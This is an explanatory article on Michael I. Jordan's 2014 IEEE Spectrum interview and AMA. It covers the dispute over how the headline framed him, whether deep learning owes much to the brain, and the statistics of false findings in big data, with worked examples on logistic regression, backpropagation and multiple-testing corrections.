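# Michael I. Jordan's 2014 IEEE Spectrum interview and Reddit AMA on deep learning and big data

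## What did Jordan say in 2014, and did the headline misrepresent him?

Michael I. Jordan (born 1956) is an American computer scientist and statistician who spent most of his career as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He is among the most influential researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing that improves programs by fitting them to data. In September 2014 he answered questions from the public in a Reddit AMA ("Ask me anything"), and in October he gave a long interview to *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He doubted that neural networks owed much to the brain, warned that careless analysis of large datasets would produce false findings, and thought that computer vision had much further to go than the press suggested. The magazine ran the interview under a headline about "the Delusions of Big Data",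 and Jordan publicly objected two days later.

### From neural networks to statistics

Jordan earned his doctorate in cognitive science at the University of California, San Diego, in 1985. One of his advisers was David Rumelhart, a psychologist central to the 1980s revival of neural networks, which are sets of simple computing units joined by adjustable connections called weights. In 1986 Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the best-known account of backpropagation, a method that computes how each weight affects the network's error by passing a signal backwards through the layers of units.

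Jordan used the method the same year in *Attractor dynamics and parallelism in a connectionist sequential machine* (1986). He was interested in speech, particularly in how speakers prepare sounds early. In the French phrase "une sinistre structure", the lips can start to round for a vowel six consonants before it arrives. A plain network of the period turned an input into an output and kept no record of its previous outputs. Jordan fed the outputs back into the network. At step n, his network has a state sₙ and a fixed plan p, which picks out the sequence to be produced, and it computes the next action as xₙ = f(sₙ, p). Backpropagation trains f. The state then changes by the rule sₙ₊₁ = μsₙ + xₙ, so if μ is between 0 and 1, the network keeps a fading memory of its past actions. A longer technical report, *Serial order* (1986), presents the design as a general theory of how sequences of actions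 are organised in time. Researchers came to call the design a Jordan network.

Jordan then taught in the department of brain and cognitive sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1988 to 1998, and afterwards in computer science and statistics at Berkeley. His subject became probabilistic models, which describe how the variables in a problem depend on one another. Many of these models take too much computation to solve exactly. The BBVA Foundation's announcement of a prize for him, *Anil Jain y Michael I. Jordan, XVII Premio Fronteras del Conocimiento* (2025), explains that in the 1990s he helped to develop variational inference, which replaces the exact calculation with an optimisation problem that gives an approximate answer. The MIT Operations Research Center's *Biographical Sketch* (2014), a seminar notice from the same autumn as the interview, lists his recent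 interests, which include graphical models, kernel machines and statistical genetics but not neural networks.

Jordan had helped to develop neural networks before he criticised them in 2014. His criticism carries some weight because he knew the mathematics well. He had also spent some twenty years on other methods, including kernel machines, a direct rival to neural networks, and a reader may reasonably consider that too.

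### Deep learning and big data in 2014

Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The idea was old, and KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014) recalls that most of the field had considered it out of fashion not long before 2014. By then it was very much back in fashion. In February, KDnuggets' *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (2014) introduced deep learning as "a breakthrough advance". LeCun had just taken charge of Facebook's new laboratory, and Hinton was working part-time at Google. In May, Andrew Ng, once Jordan's doctoral student, announced that he was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, as Nuit Blanche's *Reddit, Meetups* (2014) noted. The most prominent application was image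 recognition, in which convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over a picture, sorted photographs into a thousand categories. Like Jordan, LeCun and Hinton held Reddit AMAs that year, LeCun in May and Hinton in November.

In the 2010s, "big data" meant collecting and analysing very large datasets, often gathered for another purpose. *A Reflection on Learning from Data* (2021) traces the term's arrival in business to the research firm Gartner, which defined it by volume, velocity and variety. The promises made for big data were ambitious. *Big Data and the Little Big Bang* recalls that the writer Chris Anderson announced an age in which figures "speak for themselves", and that five years later Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier argued that sampling was becoming obsolete because analysts would soon have data on everyone. By February 2013, sceptics had a counterexample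 in Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from search queries. It was predicting more than twice the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated.

### The AMA, the interview and the reply

In the AMA, held in September 2014, a reader asked Jordan what he would do with a billion dollars. He chose research on natural language processing, the computer analysis and production of human language; the linguist Christopher Manning quotes the answer in Nautilus' *Last Words Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*. The San Francisco writer Lee Gomes interviewed Jordan for IEEE Spectrum on 3 October. *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014) presents the interview as questions and answers. The bibliography of *Big Data Analytics = Machine Learning + Cloud Computing* (2016) gives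 its publication date as 20 October. Jordan replied on 22 October on the blog of AMPLab, a Berkeley computing laboratory, in a post whose title began "Big Data, Hype, the Media and Other Provocative Words". The quotations below from the AMA and this reply come from other people's accounts, so the picture of both is partial.

Gomes asked Jordan about brain metaphors in computing, machine vision, big data and what he would do with a billion dollars. He then asked about the singularity (the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence), the P versus NP problem in the theory of computation, and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

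Many of Gomes's questions were more combative than Jordan's answers. Gomes suggested that there was a "fool's gold element" in the obsession with big data, and Jordan replied with a point about statistical strength. Asked whether he would ban using the brain as a model in computing, Jordan said no, and that people should take inspiration wherever they find it. When Gomes protested that academics are often desperate for press coverage, Jordan agreed: "Yes, it's a partnership."

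### The headline and lead-in against the transcript

An editor at the magazine wrote the headline, and Gomes wrote the opening paragraph, as Gomes explained in comments on Bob Carpenter's post about the affair on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Jordan saw neither before publication but, according to Gomes, saw and approved everything else. The dispute is therefore about a few phrases, and readers can check each of them against what Jordan said.

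The phrase "Delusions of Big Data" gave the most offence. In the transcript, Jordan predicted a backlash in which people would declare big data dead, and he regretted it in advance because the field is "real, and it's needed". He told Gomes that the right attitude to health data lies somewhere between complete scepticism and complete optimism. If the headline means that big data is itself a delusion, that is the opposite of his view. It can also be read more mildly, as referring to delusions people have about big data, and Jordan certainly thought there were some. He said that companies had overpromised, and when Gomes asked whether people underestimated the danger of chance findings, he answered "Definitely."

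The milder reading is fair to Jordan, but the rest of the headline, "and Other Huge Engineering Efforts", makes that reading less likely because it presents big data as one of several large engineering projects that have gone wrong. Jordan's complaint was nearly the reverse, that data analysis did not yet have a proper engineering discipline behind it. He thought that building one would take decades and that society would eventually need guarantees like those civil engineers can give for a bridge.

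The line under the headline refers to "Big-data boondoggles", meaning pointless projects that waste money. This exaggerates Jordan's view. He expected a bubble to burst, but he also said that some fraction of the hypotheses from any analysis would be useful, though nobody would know which fraction.

The bridge comparison is the fairest part of the lead-in. Gomes wrote that overeager adoption of big data was likely to cause analytical catastrophes comparable to "a national epidemic of collapsing bridges". The comparison came from Jordan, who said that if he built thousands of bridges without any science, many would fall down and "great disasters will occur". He added that data analysis was at roughly this stage. Gomes's word "epidemic" exaggerates a little, because Jordan spoke of making disastrous decisions with data "occasionally", alongside the occasional real success. Still, the sentence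 gives readers a decent idea of what worried Jordan.

Gomes also described the designers of brain-inspired chips as engaged in "a faith-based undertaking likely to prove a fool's errand". The first half is close to Jordan's own words. He said that work of this kind rested "on faith", specifically the faith that if engineers build something like a brain, its uses will become clear. The second half goes beyond him because it predicts failure, whereas Jordan said there was "no clear reason that hope should be borne out". He had also opened his answer by saying that he wanted to be careful, and he qualified his description of the research with "if I understand correctly".

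The lead-in misrepresents Jordan most in its sentence about Newton, which says that "we are no further along with computer vision" than physics was when Isaac Newton sat under his apple tree. Jordan did use the apple as an analogy, but his point was that deep learning had solved part of a vast problem, and that claiming it had solved all of vision was like claiming that physics was complete once the apple had fallen. He immediately added that people had learned something about forces and acceleration, and "That was important." Vision researchers, likewise, "now have a tool that solves a certain class of problems". He thought it had been clear for some time that face recognition could be solved. Jordan did believe that vision had a long way to go, which is a partial defense of Gomes's sentence, but the words "no further along" contradict him by denying the progress he acknowledged.

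Gomes opened with claims about bridges, chips and Newton, remarked that they might sound like the ravings of a crackpot, and then wrote, "In fact, the opinions belong to IEEE Fellow Michael I. Jordan". This explicitly attributes all three opinions to Jordan, but he held only one as stated. He held another in a weaker form and did not hold the third.

### Jordan's objection and Gomes's defence

Jordan's central objection reached a computer science mailing list at the University of California, Santa Barbara, on 23 October. A few minutes after a subscriber recommended the interview, Domagoj (2014), in *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan*, answered that Jordan had apparently been misrepresented and quoted Jordan's reply. Jordan wrote that anyone who knew him or had heard his recent talks knew that he did not consider big data "a delusion at all". He called it "a transformative topic, one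 that is changing academia, and is changing society". This is warmer than anything he said about big data in the printed interview, but it does not conflict with the interview, since a topic can transform society and still be full of bad statistics.

Bob Carpenter took Jordan's side. His post compared the case to an earlier one, in which Gelman had responded to a *New York Times* article with a post titled "No, I didn't say that". Carpenter added that stories in fields he knew almost always struck him as inaccurate, so he had come to mistrust journalists on fields he didn't know. He did not identify any particular error in the interview, which left him open to criticism when the interview's author joined the comments.

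Gomes called the headline of Carpenter's post "spectacularly wrong". He had recorded and transcribed his conversation with Jordan, edited the transcript, and sent it to Jordan as they had agreed. Jordan returned it with a few minor corrections. Jordan had said every word that the magazine quoted, and he did not dispute the transcript. By Gomes's account, he conceded in his reply that the core of the article was "actually me in my own words". Gomes would not post the tape, partly because the published text covered barely half of their conversation.

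This fully answers the charge of misquotation, but not a complaint about the two pieces of text that Jordan never saw. Gomes knew he needed a separate argument for those, so he listed Jordan's stronger remarks to show that the headline had captured their spirit. Jordan had said, among other things, that it was "patently false" to see neuroscience behind deep learning, that many hard problems in vision remained, and that much of the machine learning literature lacked error bars (stated ranges of uncertainty). Gomes also cited the predicted "big-data winter", a collapse of confidence and funding. The list shows that Jordan was blunt, but most of it concerns the brain, while the headline leads with big data. Nothing in it supports the word "delusions" in the sense that Jordan rejected, or the sentence about Newton.

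Gomes also described Jordan's complaint as being about the headline, but it seems to have been broader. In a passage Gomes quoted, Jordan invited readers to look at the title *and the first paragraph*, guess from them what the interview contained, and then read it. Gomes wrote the first paragraph, which has the more serious distortions.

Gomes conceded that in retrospect he would happily have shown Jordan both texts, and that "changing a word or two would have avoided this whole mess", which is probably true of the headline. He wrote that he had never imagined Jordan would object, and had even congratulated the editor on capturing the essence of the interview. He remained angry about the harm to his reputation, and thought it ironic that Jordan, of all people, had given his own reply a provocative title.

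Other readers of the blog were divided. Fernando, who had read the interview, found no "glaring difference" between it and its title and introduction. He thought the title was catchy and exaggerated, as one expects from a journalist, and that Jordan was being unfair, because Jordan's reply amounted to saying he had meant something other than what he said. Another reader admired Jordan's answers and advised ignoring "the interviewer's attempts to lead" him. In a postscript to Carpenter's post, Gelman wrote that the story was "perhaps not so clear" and pointed readers to Gomes's comment. He later wrote that Jordan, Gomes and LeCun (who had joined the argument on Facebook) all seemed reasonable and seemed to be saying much the same thing.

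Readers who had the transcript, as Fernando did, could correct the lead-in for themselves, and several early bloggers did. On 21 October, Event Processing Thinking's *Michael Jordan on the delusions of big data* (2014) borrowed the headline, but its summary was mild and accurate, saying that big data was "over-promising" and that some of the bridges in Jordan's analogy would stay up. Boing Boing (2014) quoted Jordan's explanation of chance findings at length. In the site's forum, under the title *Mercilessly pricking the bubbles of AI, Big Data, machine learning*, one reader wrote that experts are often sceptical of grand claims about their own field because they fear a backlash, and the media then report that a famous person thinks the field is rubbish. The reader had seen this happen to geneticists after the Human Genome Project.

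Something similar happened on Slashdot, a technology news site where readers submit and discuss stories. agent elevator (2014), in *Machine Learning Expert Michael Jordan On the Delusions of Big Data*, said that Jordan "skewers a bunch of sacred cows, basically saying that", then pasted in Gomes's sentences about the bridges, the chips and Newton almost word for word, without the framing that marked them as a journalist's introduction. The first comments date from 23 October, the day after Jordan's reply. One of the earliest quoted the Newton sentence, which Jordan had neither said nor approved, and agreed with it because software still could not reliably tell whether a photograph contained a dog or a house. Another commenter replied that self-driving cars proved it wrong, a third pointed out that those cars relied on laser sensors and detailed maps, and the argument continued.

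## Was he right that deep learning owes little to the brain?

Jordan made four separate claims about the brain in his interview with Gomes:

- Each unit in a neural network is a "cartoon" of a neuron.
- Backpropagation, the method behind most of deep learning's success, was a step away from neural realism, the belief that a system will be more intelligent because it shares some feature of the brain.
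- Deep learning does not rest on an understanding of how the brain works.
- Engineers who build brain-like chips have an architecture but no learning algorithm to go with it.

Jordan accepted that the brain metaphor can help engineers, and he refused to ban it. He gave the example of the early 1980s, when most computers carried out a stored program one instruction at a time and the idea of a highly parallel brain encouraged researchers to try something else. He objected to people who use the brain "to make claims about what we've achieved".

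### A neuron and a logistic regression

Call a unit's inputs x and its weights w, and let it add a constant b to the weighted total. If its nonlinear function is the logistic curve, the output is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))).

Statisticians call this logistic regression and use it to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. Jordan dated it to the 1950s and called it "exactly the same little piece of architecture".

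If w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and x = (1, 0.5), the total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so p = 0.731. If the right answer is yes (y = 1), the usual penalty, cross-entropy loss, is −log p, or about 0.313. Its gradient with respect to the weights (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) is (p − y)x = −0.269 × (1, 0.5) = (−0.269, −0.134). Training moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction, so both rise and p moves closer to 1. A statistician who fits a logistic regression by gradient descent does the same arithmetic.

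Jordan was right that the formula is not distinctively neural, since statisticians reached a very similar one for other reasons. But this proves less about history than he implied. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as an all-or-none logic device in 1943. They were thinking about neurons when they wrote down their formula, and by Jordan's own dating it came before the statistical one.

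The word "cartoon" still fits. A single unit cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. The total would have to be negative when both inputs are off, so b < 0, and positive when either is on alone, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b > 0, so the unit would wrongly give a yes when both inputs are on. An artificial network needs a hidden layer to compute exclusive or, but a single human neuron may not. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, review evidence that in the human cortex, a single branch of a dendrite, the tree on which a neuron receives its signals, can compute exclusive or. Halilovic, in *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, reports a 2026 study in which individual neurons performed several computations at once across their branches.

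### Sending the error backwards

Now suppose the inputs 1 and 0.5 are the outputs of two hidden units, which have their own weights and pass on any positive total unchanged. Backpropagation must calculate how those earlier weights should change.

It starts from the error at the output, p − y = −0.269, and multiplies it by the weight that connects each hidden unit to the output. The hidden unit with the weight of 2 receives −0.538, so its output should rise. The one with the weight of −1 receives +0.269, so its output should fall. If some input u feeds the unit that received −0.538, the gradient for that connection is −0.538u. In a deeper network the same step repeats, layer by layer:

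δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼ δₖ.

Here δⱼ is the error signal for unit j, f′(aⱼ) is the slope of its nonlinear function at its current total, and wₖⱼ is the weight on the connection from unit j to unit k in the next layer.

The term wₖⱼ is hard to reconcile with biology. Without the 2 and the −1, there is no way to tell that one hidden unit should do more and the other less. Those numbers are the strengths of the units' outgoing connections. A computer program can look them up, but a neuron has no obvious way to read the strength of its synapses on other cells. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) states that the feedback pathway must use the transpose of the forward weights, which amounts to a second set of connections running the other way with identical strengths. The paper adds that the network must store its activity from the forward pass for a separate backward pass. In backpropagation,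 the change at each synapse also depends on every neuron downstream, whereas experiments suggest that a cortical synapse changes according to the two cells it joins, perhaps with help from a chemical signal broadcast to many cells.

Jordan put his own objection more loosely, saying that artificial networks have "bidirectional signals that the brain doesn't have". As worded, that is wrong. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, describes two-way excitatory connections as a well-established property of the neocortex, the large outer part of the mammalian brain. It is uncertain whether these connections have the matching weights that backpropagation requires.

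Exact matching may also matter less than it seems. A method called feedback alignment sends the error back through random weights and still gives a usable, though approximate, learning signal. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural architectures and the rules that train them, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) nevertheless rate feedback alignment's biological motivation as weak and say backpropagation has none.

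### What Hinton and LeCun said

During Hinton's AMA in November 2014, a reader asked him about Jordan's interview. Hinton shared Jordan's feeling about the hype, KDnuggets reported, but insisted that much of the motivation for deep networks "did come from looking at the brain". According to his biography for the session, his aim was to discover an efficient learning procedure and to show "that this is how the brain learns to see".

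Hinton and Jordan disagreed less about backpropagation itself than this suggests. Hinton thought there was "a small chance that the cortex really is doing backpropagation", and that researchers were probably a long way from understanding how the brain learns. Jordan thought it "pretty clear" that the brain doesn't use backpropagation.

Hinton's better argument was about history. In *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, an interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly, he recalled that AI researchers used to mock his camp by saying that nobody looks at a bumblebee to design a 747. He replied that without inspiration from the brain, the people who persisted with neural networks "probably wouldn't have gone in that direction". This claim is about why people chose a research programme, so Jordan's point about the formula does not affect it.

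LeCun sounded more like Jordan. In a 2015 IEEE Spectrum interview with Gomes, quoted at length in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he said his least favourite description of deep learning was "It works just like the brain". He accepted that it took inspiration from biology, but said that many components came from theory, intuition or trial and error, and that his models "do not aspire to be models of the brain". He also thought the comparison was dangerous because it gave the subject an "aura of magic" and encouraged claims that the field could not fulfil. He said such claims had already brought on several AI winters. Jordan had made much the same complaint a few months earlier.

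LeCun had not always kept such a distance. According to MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (2015), by 1995 he had spent almost a decade on the unpopular idea of crudely mimicking certain features of the brain. In *L'apprentissage Profond*, the slides for his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) compares the brain to the birds and bats that proved heavier-than-air flight possible. The French engineer Clément Ader copied the bat, and his machine left the ground in 1890, thirteen years before the Wright brothers flew. LeCun advises drawing inspiration from the brain without copying it.

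### How much neuroscience went into the design?

Convolutional networks are the hardest case for Jordan's claim, and he called them the main success story of the current wave. They descend from the Neocognitron, a network from around 1980 that alternates two kinds of layer, modeled on the simple and complex cells that physiologists had found in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to an edge in one place, and a complex cell responds to the same edge across a range of places. Al Mubasher and Awad treat this as a real case of biology constraining an architecture.

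They put the modern convolutional network in their lowest category, "none or historical inspiration", along with the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The Neocognitron learned by a local rule, in which each connection changes according to the activity at its two ends. Its successors kept some of its layout but replaced the rule with backpropagation. The lowest category seems slightly harsh for convolutional networks, given that ancestry, but it fairly describes how people have designed them since.

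There is some disagreement about transformers. Hu and colleagues trace the idea of attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to the biological study of attention. But a shared name and a loose idea are weak evidence that transformers owe something to the brain. Attention in a transformer is a weighted average whose weights come from comparing vectors, and no part of that calculation is based on measurements of a brain.

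Jordan's claim is therefore correct as he stated it. He denied that deep learning uses an *understanding* of how the brain learns, decides or handles large amounts of data, and nobody had such an understanding. The broader claim that neuroscience contributed nothing would be wrong, because it did contribute to computer vision.

### Does the cortex do something like backpropagation?

Neuroscientists know more about this than they did in 2014. The best experiment is by Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, which appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Error signals are hard to look for in a brain because nobody knows which neurons should be more active and which less. The team solved this by setting the rule themselves. They connected two groups of four or five neurons in a mouse's cortex to a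 striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and activity in the other turned it away.

As six mice learned the task, the team compared activity in each neuron's body with activity in its distant dendrites, where theorists had suspected that feedback arrives. When the error shrank, the dendritic signals grew relatively stronger in the helpful neurons and weaker in the unhelpful ones. When the error grew, the pattern reversed. A single reward signal broadcast to every cell would have pushed both groups the same way. When the team activated inhibitory cells that quieten these dendrites, the signals disappeared and learning suffered. Mark Harnett, who led the work, told MIT that it was the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

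This important finding removes one old reason for thinking that the brain could not do anything so precise, but it falls well short of showing that the brain uses backpropagation. As Francioni and colleagues point out, other learning algorithms also use a separate signal for each neuron. The signals the team found tracked how fast the error was changing, whereas textbook backpropagation uses the error itself. The team also could not say whether these signals alter synapses. Quietening the dendrites made the neurons less active in general, which could have disturbed learning in other ways. Because the chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, the experiment did not test whether an error can travel back through several layers, which is where the problem of the outgoing weights arises.

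O'Reilly makes the most confident case that the cortex approximates backpropagation. In his theory, the network settles into a prediction in the first half of a cycle of about 200 milliseconds, and into the actual outcome in the second half. The error is the change in each neuron's activity between the halves. It spreads through ordinary two-way connections, so the brain needs no special cells to carry it. He cites an experiment he co-authored, which stimulated pairs of connected neurons in a dish at one rate for 100 milliseconds and another rate for the next 100. Going from 25 to 50 pulses a second strengthened the synapse, and going from 50 to 25 weakened it. Constant stimulation at either rate had no net effect. This is hard to reconcile with the older theory that synapses strengthen when both cells are very active, because constant stimulation at 50 pulses a second involved the most activity.

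The result supports the rule at a single synapse. O'Reilly bases his larger conclusion on a different argument, that the cortex must be doing some version of backpropagation because no other algorithm has come close to it in practice. This argument is weak because engineers have not invented every possible learning algorithm, and evolution could have produced one they haven't. O'Reilly calls his conclusion "deliberately provocative" and asks for more experiments.

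Computer models show that the idea is at least workable. In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning*, multilayer networks under strict biological constraints learned from errors computed locally in simulated dendrites. Other researchers remain agnostic. In *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026), Qianli Liao, who works partly in Harnett's laboratory, said that current AI "doesn't necessarily use a learning algorithm that is used by the brain". His team studies networks that organise their learning machinery from simple rules, since a brain has no outside designer.

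Jordan was probably right that the brain does not run the textbook backpropagation algorithm. But he said it doesn't do "something like that", and he was too sure of this broader claim. Hinton's view that there was a small chance it does now looks like the better estimate, though perhaps a little low. This doesn't undermine what Jordan said about the origins of deep learning, because these neuroscientists took an algorithm from machine learning and looked for it in the cortex decades after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had published it.

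### Networks that turn out to resemble brains

The same point about timing applies to a popular argument for the opposite view. Researchers record a person's brain activity during a story, feed the same story to a language model, and test how well the model's internal values predict the recordings. The predictions are better than chance, and people often take this as a sign that the brain and the model work alike.

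*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) tested that inference with listeners in Mandarin, English and French. The match held in all three languages, but neither word predictability nor the amount of compression in each layer explained which layers matched best. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that brains and models share a computation. It favors the weaker explanation that both contain stable information about what words mean.

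Two other studies point the same way. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), the match stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which is small by current standards. Compressing the models damaged their handling of grammar and discourse, often without reducing the match. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), Linsley, Feng and Serre found on three benchmarks that vision networks used to become more like the primate visual system as their accuracy improved, but that this trend has since levelled off and in some cases reversed.

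Even a perfect match would not show that neuroscience guided the design. Two systems that learn from similar sentences or photographs can arrive at similar representations because the material has structure that any good learner would pick up. Evidence of influence has to come from what the designers knew and used at the time, as it does for the Neocognitron, and not from brain scans made years later.

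### Brain-like chips

In August 2014, two months before the interview, IBM unveiled TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip (one designed to imitate neurons and synapses). It had a million electronic neurons and 256 million synapses and used very little power. It could run a network that engineers had trained elsewhere, but it could not learn. Although Jordan did not name TrueNorth to Gomes, it fits his complaint that such research was not "coupled with a learning system that takes in data and solves problems".

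In 2026 that gap is still open. Al Mubasher and Awad include newer neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, in their survey and find that these chips suit networks that communicate in occasional spikes, as neurons do. The chips do not by themselves provide a way to train such networks at scale. A spike either happens or doesn't, so it has no useful slope for backpropagation. The spiking networks that do scale replace the spike with a smooth curve during training and send errors back through that curve. Even the most brain-like networks therefore depend on a version of the method that Jordan called a step away from neural realism.

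Backpropagation is a poor fit for neuromorphic chips. Hu and colleagues explain that it has to store each layer's activity until the error comes back and keep its forward and backward passes in step, while memory and communication are scarce on neuromorphic hardware. Large language models instead train on huge clusters of graphics processors (GPUs), and Google also uses its own Tensor Processing Units. Both are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, and neither imitates a neuron. The clusters use megawatts of power, while a human brain uses about 20 watts, which is a good reason to keep working on neuromorphic hardware.

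Supporters of neuromorphic computing can reply that backpropagation has had an unfair advantage. Al Mubasher and Awad invoke the "hardware lottery", the idea that the learning rule that wins is the one that suits existing hardware. GPUs suit backpropagation, so researchers improve it, and local rules get less attention than they may deserve. This is a reasonable defence of the chips' potential, and Jordan never predicted that they would fail, but it does less to answer his actual complaint. A chip that suits local learning still needs a local rule that can train a large network, and the largest systems in the survey still learn mainly by backpropagation or its close relatives.

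## Was he right about false findings and a big-data winter?

Jordan warned that big data can produce false findings because it lets people test so many hypotheses. He asked Gomes to picture a database with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them, such as age or income. An analyst who wants to predict heart attacks can try every column, then every pair of columns, then longer combinations. Jordan said more data gives people a larger "appetite for hypotheses". If that appetite grows faster than the statistical strength of the data, many of their conclusions will be false.

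### More hypotheses than the data can support

Suppose every column holds a yes or a no. For each column, a combination such as "lives in Beijing, cycles to work, is not over 50" can require a yes, require a no, or ignore it, so d columns allow 3ᵈ combinations. With 168 columns, that is about 10⁸⁰ combinations, which is a common estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Jordan made the same comparison with databases of millions of columns in mind.

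Now take 20 people, some of whom have had a heart attack, and 10 million attributes that are nothing but independent coin flips. A given attribute agrees with the outcome for one person half the time, and for all 20 people with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. The expected number of perfect matches is

10,000,000 / 2²⁰ ≈ 9.5.

The analyst would find nine or ten perfect predictors of heart attacks, all worthless. They wouldn't need 10 million separate measurements. Just 24 coin-flip columns give over 16 million rules of the form "an odd number of these columns are yes", and each rule behaves like another coin flip.

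Adding more people reduces the problem, because each extra person halves the expected number of perfect matches. With 40 people, it falls to about 0.00001. An analyst who doubles the number of hypotheses needs only one more person to compensate. A database with many rows is therefore fairly safe, but many columns make false findings more likely because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Jordan said that in "any particular database" he could find a combination of columns that predicts any outcome perfectly. That is true if the database has more columns than people, or if he allows very complicated combinations, but it isn't true of simple rules in a table with many rows and few columns.

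Perfect matches are an extreme case. More often, researchers test each hypothesis and accept the ones that pass a threshold. The share of these discoveries that are false depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true. Suppose researchers who are mostly fishing test 10,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. At the conventional 5% threshold, a false hypothesis passes 5% of the time. If the tests have 80% power, a true hypothesis passes 80% of the time. The researchers should expect 80 true discoveries and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones, so 86% of their discoveries would be false. If 5,000 of the hypotheses had been true, the same tests would have produced 4,000 true discoveries and 250 false ones, so only 6% would be false.

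### What a correction costs

Statisticians have long had ways to limit false positives. Jordan mentioned methods for controlling the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the hypotheses tested. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. In this example, it lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.000005 and the expected number of false discoveries from 495 to about 0.05.

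The correction also removes most of the true discoveries. In a standard two-sided test, 80% power at the 5% threshold means that the real effect is about 2.8 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). The uncorrected threshold is 1.96 standard errors and the corrected one is 4.57. Estimates of an effect of 2.8 exceed the corrected threshold only about 4% of the time, so the researchers would find roughly 4 of the 100 true effects instead of 80. To restore 80% power, they would need about 3.7 times as much data.

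A compromise is to tolerate a few mistakes. In 1995 the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of discoveries that are false. If the researchers accept a share of 10%, the threshold in this example is about 0.0002, and they can expect 18 true discoveries and 2 false ones. That is many more true discoveries than 4, but still far fewer than 80. Jordan was right that data analysts would need either to use more data or to miss some discoveries if they wanted reliable findings.

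### Why large networks could do without his guarantees

In both examples, the researchers pick a hypothesis because it fits the data and then offer the same data as evidence for it. If they tested one of the perfect predictors of heart attacks on 20 new people, it would be right for about ten of them, and they would see that it was a fluke. Machine-learning researchers routinely do this kind of test by training a model on some of the data and testing it on the rest.

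The protection is surprisingly strong. Suppose that a model is final before anyone tests it on n new cases, drawn at random from the population of interest. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ the measured error rate is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true one. For 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, that is 1.4 percentage points. The number of weights in the model does not appear in the formula, so a network with a billion weights gets the same error bar as a logistic regression with three. If researchers try 1,000 models on the same cases, 2/δ becomes 2,000/δ and the margin for all of them widens only to 2.3 points. (This assumes that nobody used the earlier scores to design the later models, which in practice researchers often do.)

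This largely explains how engineers could succeed with large networks, and eventually with language models trained on enormous amounts of text, before anyone had the theory Jordan wanted. They did not have to know which patterns in a network were real. If too many were spurious, the network did badly on new data and they tried another.

In Jordan's bridge analogy, testing on fresh data would be like driving loaded lorries over each bridge before opening it. The builders find out which bridges stand, even if they can't explain why. Jordan had said that people who ignored error bars would not know their good results from their disastrous ones in advance, and a proper test removes some of that ignorance. But the test only covers the loads the lorries carry. A test score is also an average, so a diagnostic model that is right 95% of the time might make most of its mistakes on one group of patients,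 and the score gives no error bar for any particular patient. Mistakes are also more serious in a hospital's diagnoses than in a shop's music recommendations. Jordan said there was "nothing wrong" with exploratory work of this kind, but he thought society would eventually need more.

New data do not settle questions about causes either. In one of Jordan's examples, a dataset seems to show that people who eat oat bran avoid stomach cancer. Even if the pattern appeared in every new sample, the people who eat oat bran might be healthier in other ways. A reader raised this objection to big data in a comment on Bob Carpenter's post about the interview. Another replied that A/B testing had made companies very interested in causes. In an A/B test, a website shows different versions of a page to different visitors and compares the results.

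### When the test data mislead

Jordan later published an example from his own family in "Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" (Harvard Data Science Review, July 2019). During his wife's pregnancy, an ultrasound showed white spots near the baby's heart. A geneticist told the couple that the spots were a marker for Down syndrome and that the risk was now 1 in 20. She suggested amniocentesis, which carries a small risk of miscarriage. Jordan looked up the research and found that the link came from a British study, about a decade old, that had used a lower-resolution machine than the hospital's. He concluded that the new machine was probably picking up specks that the old one would have missed. The geneticist then recalled that diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test, and their daughter was born healthy.

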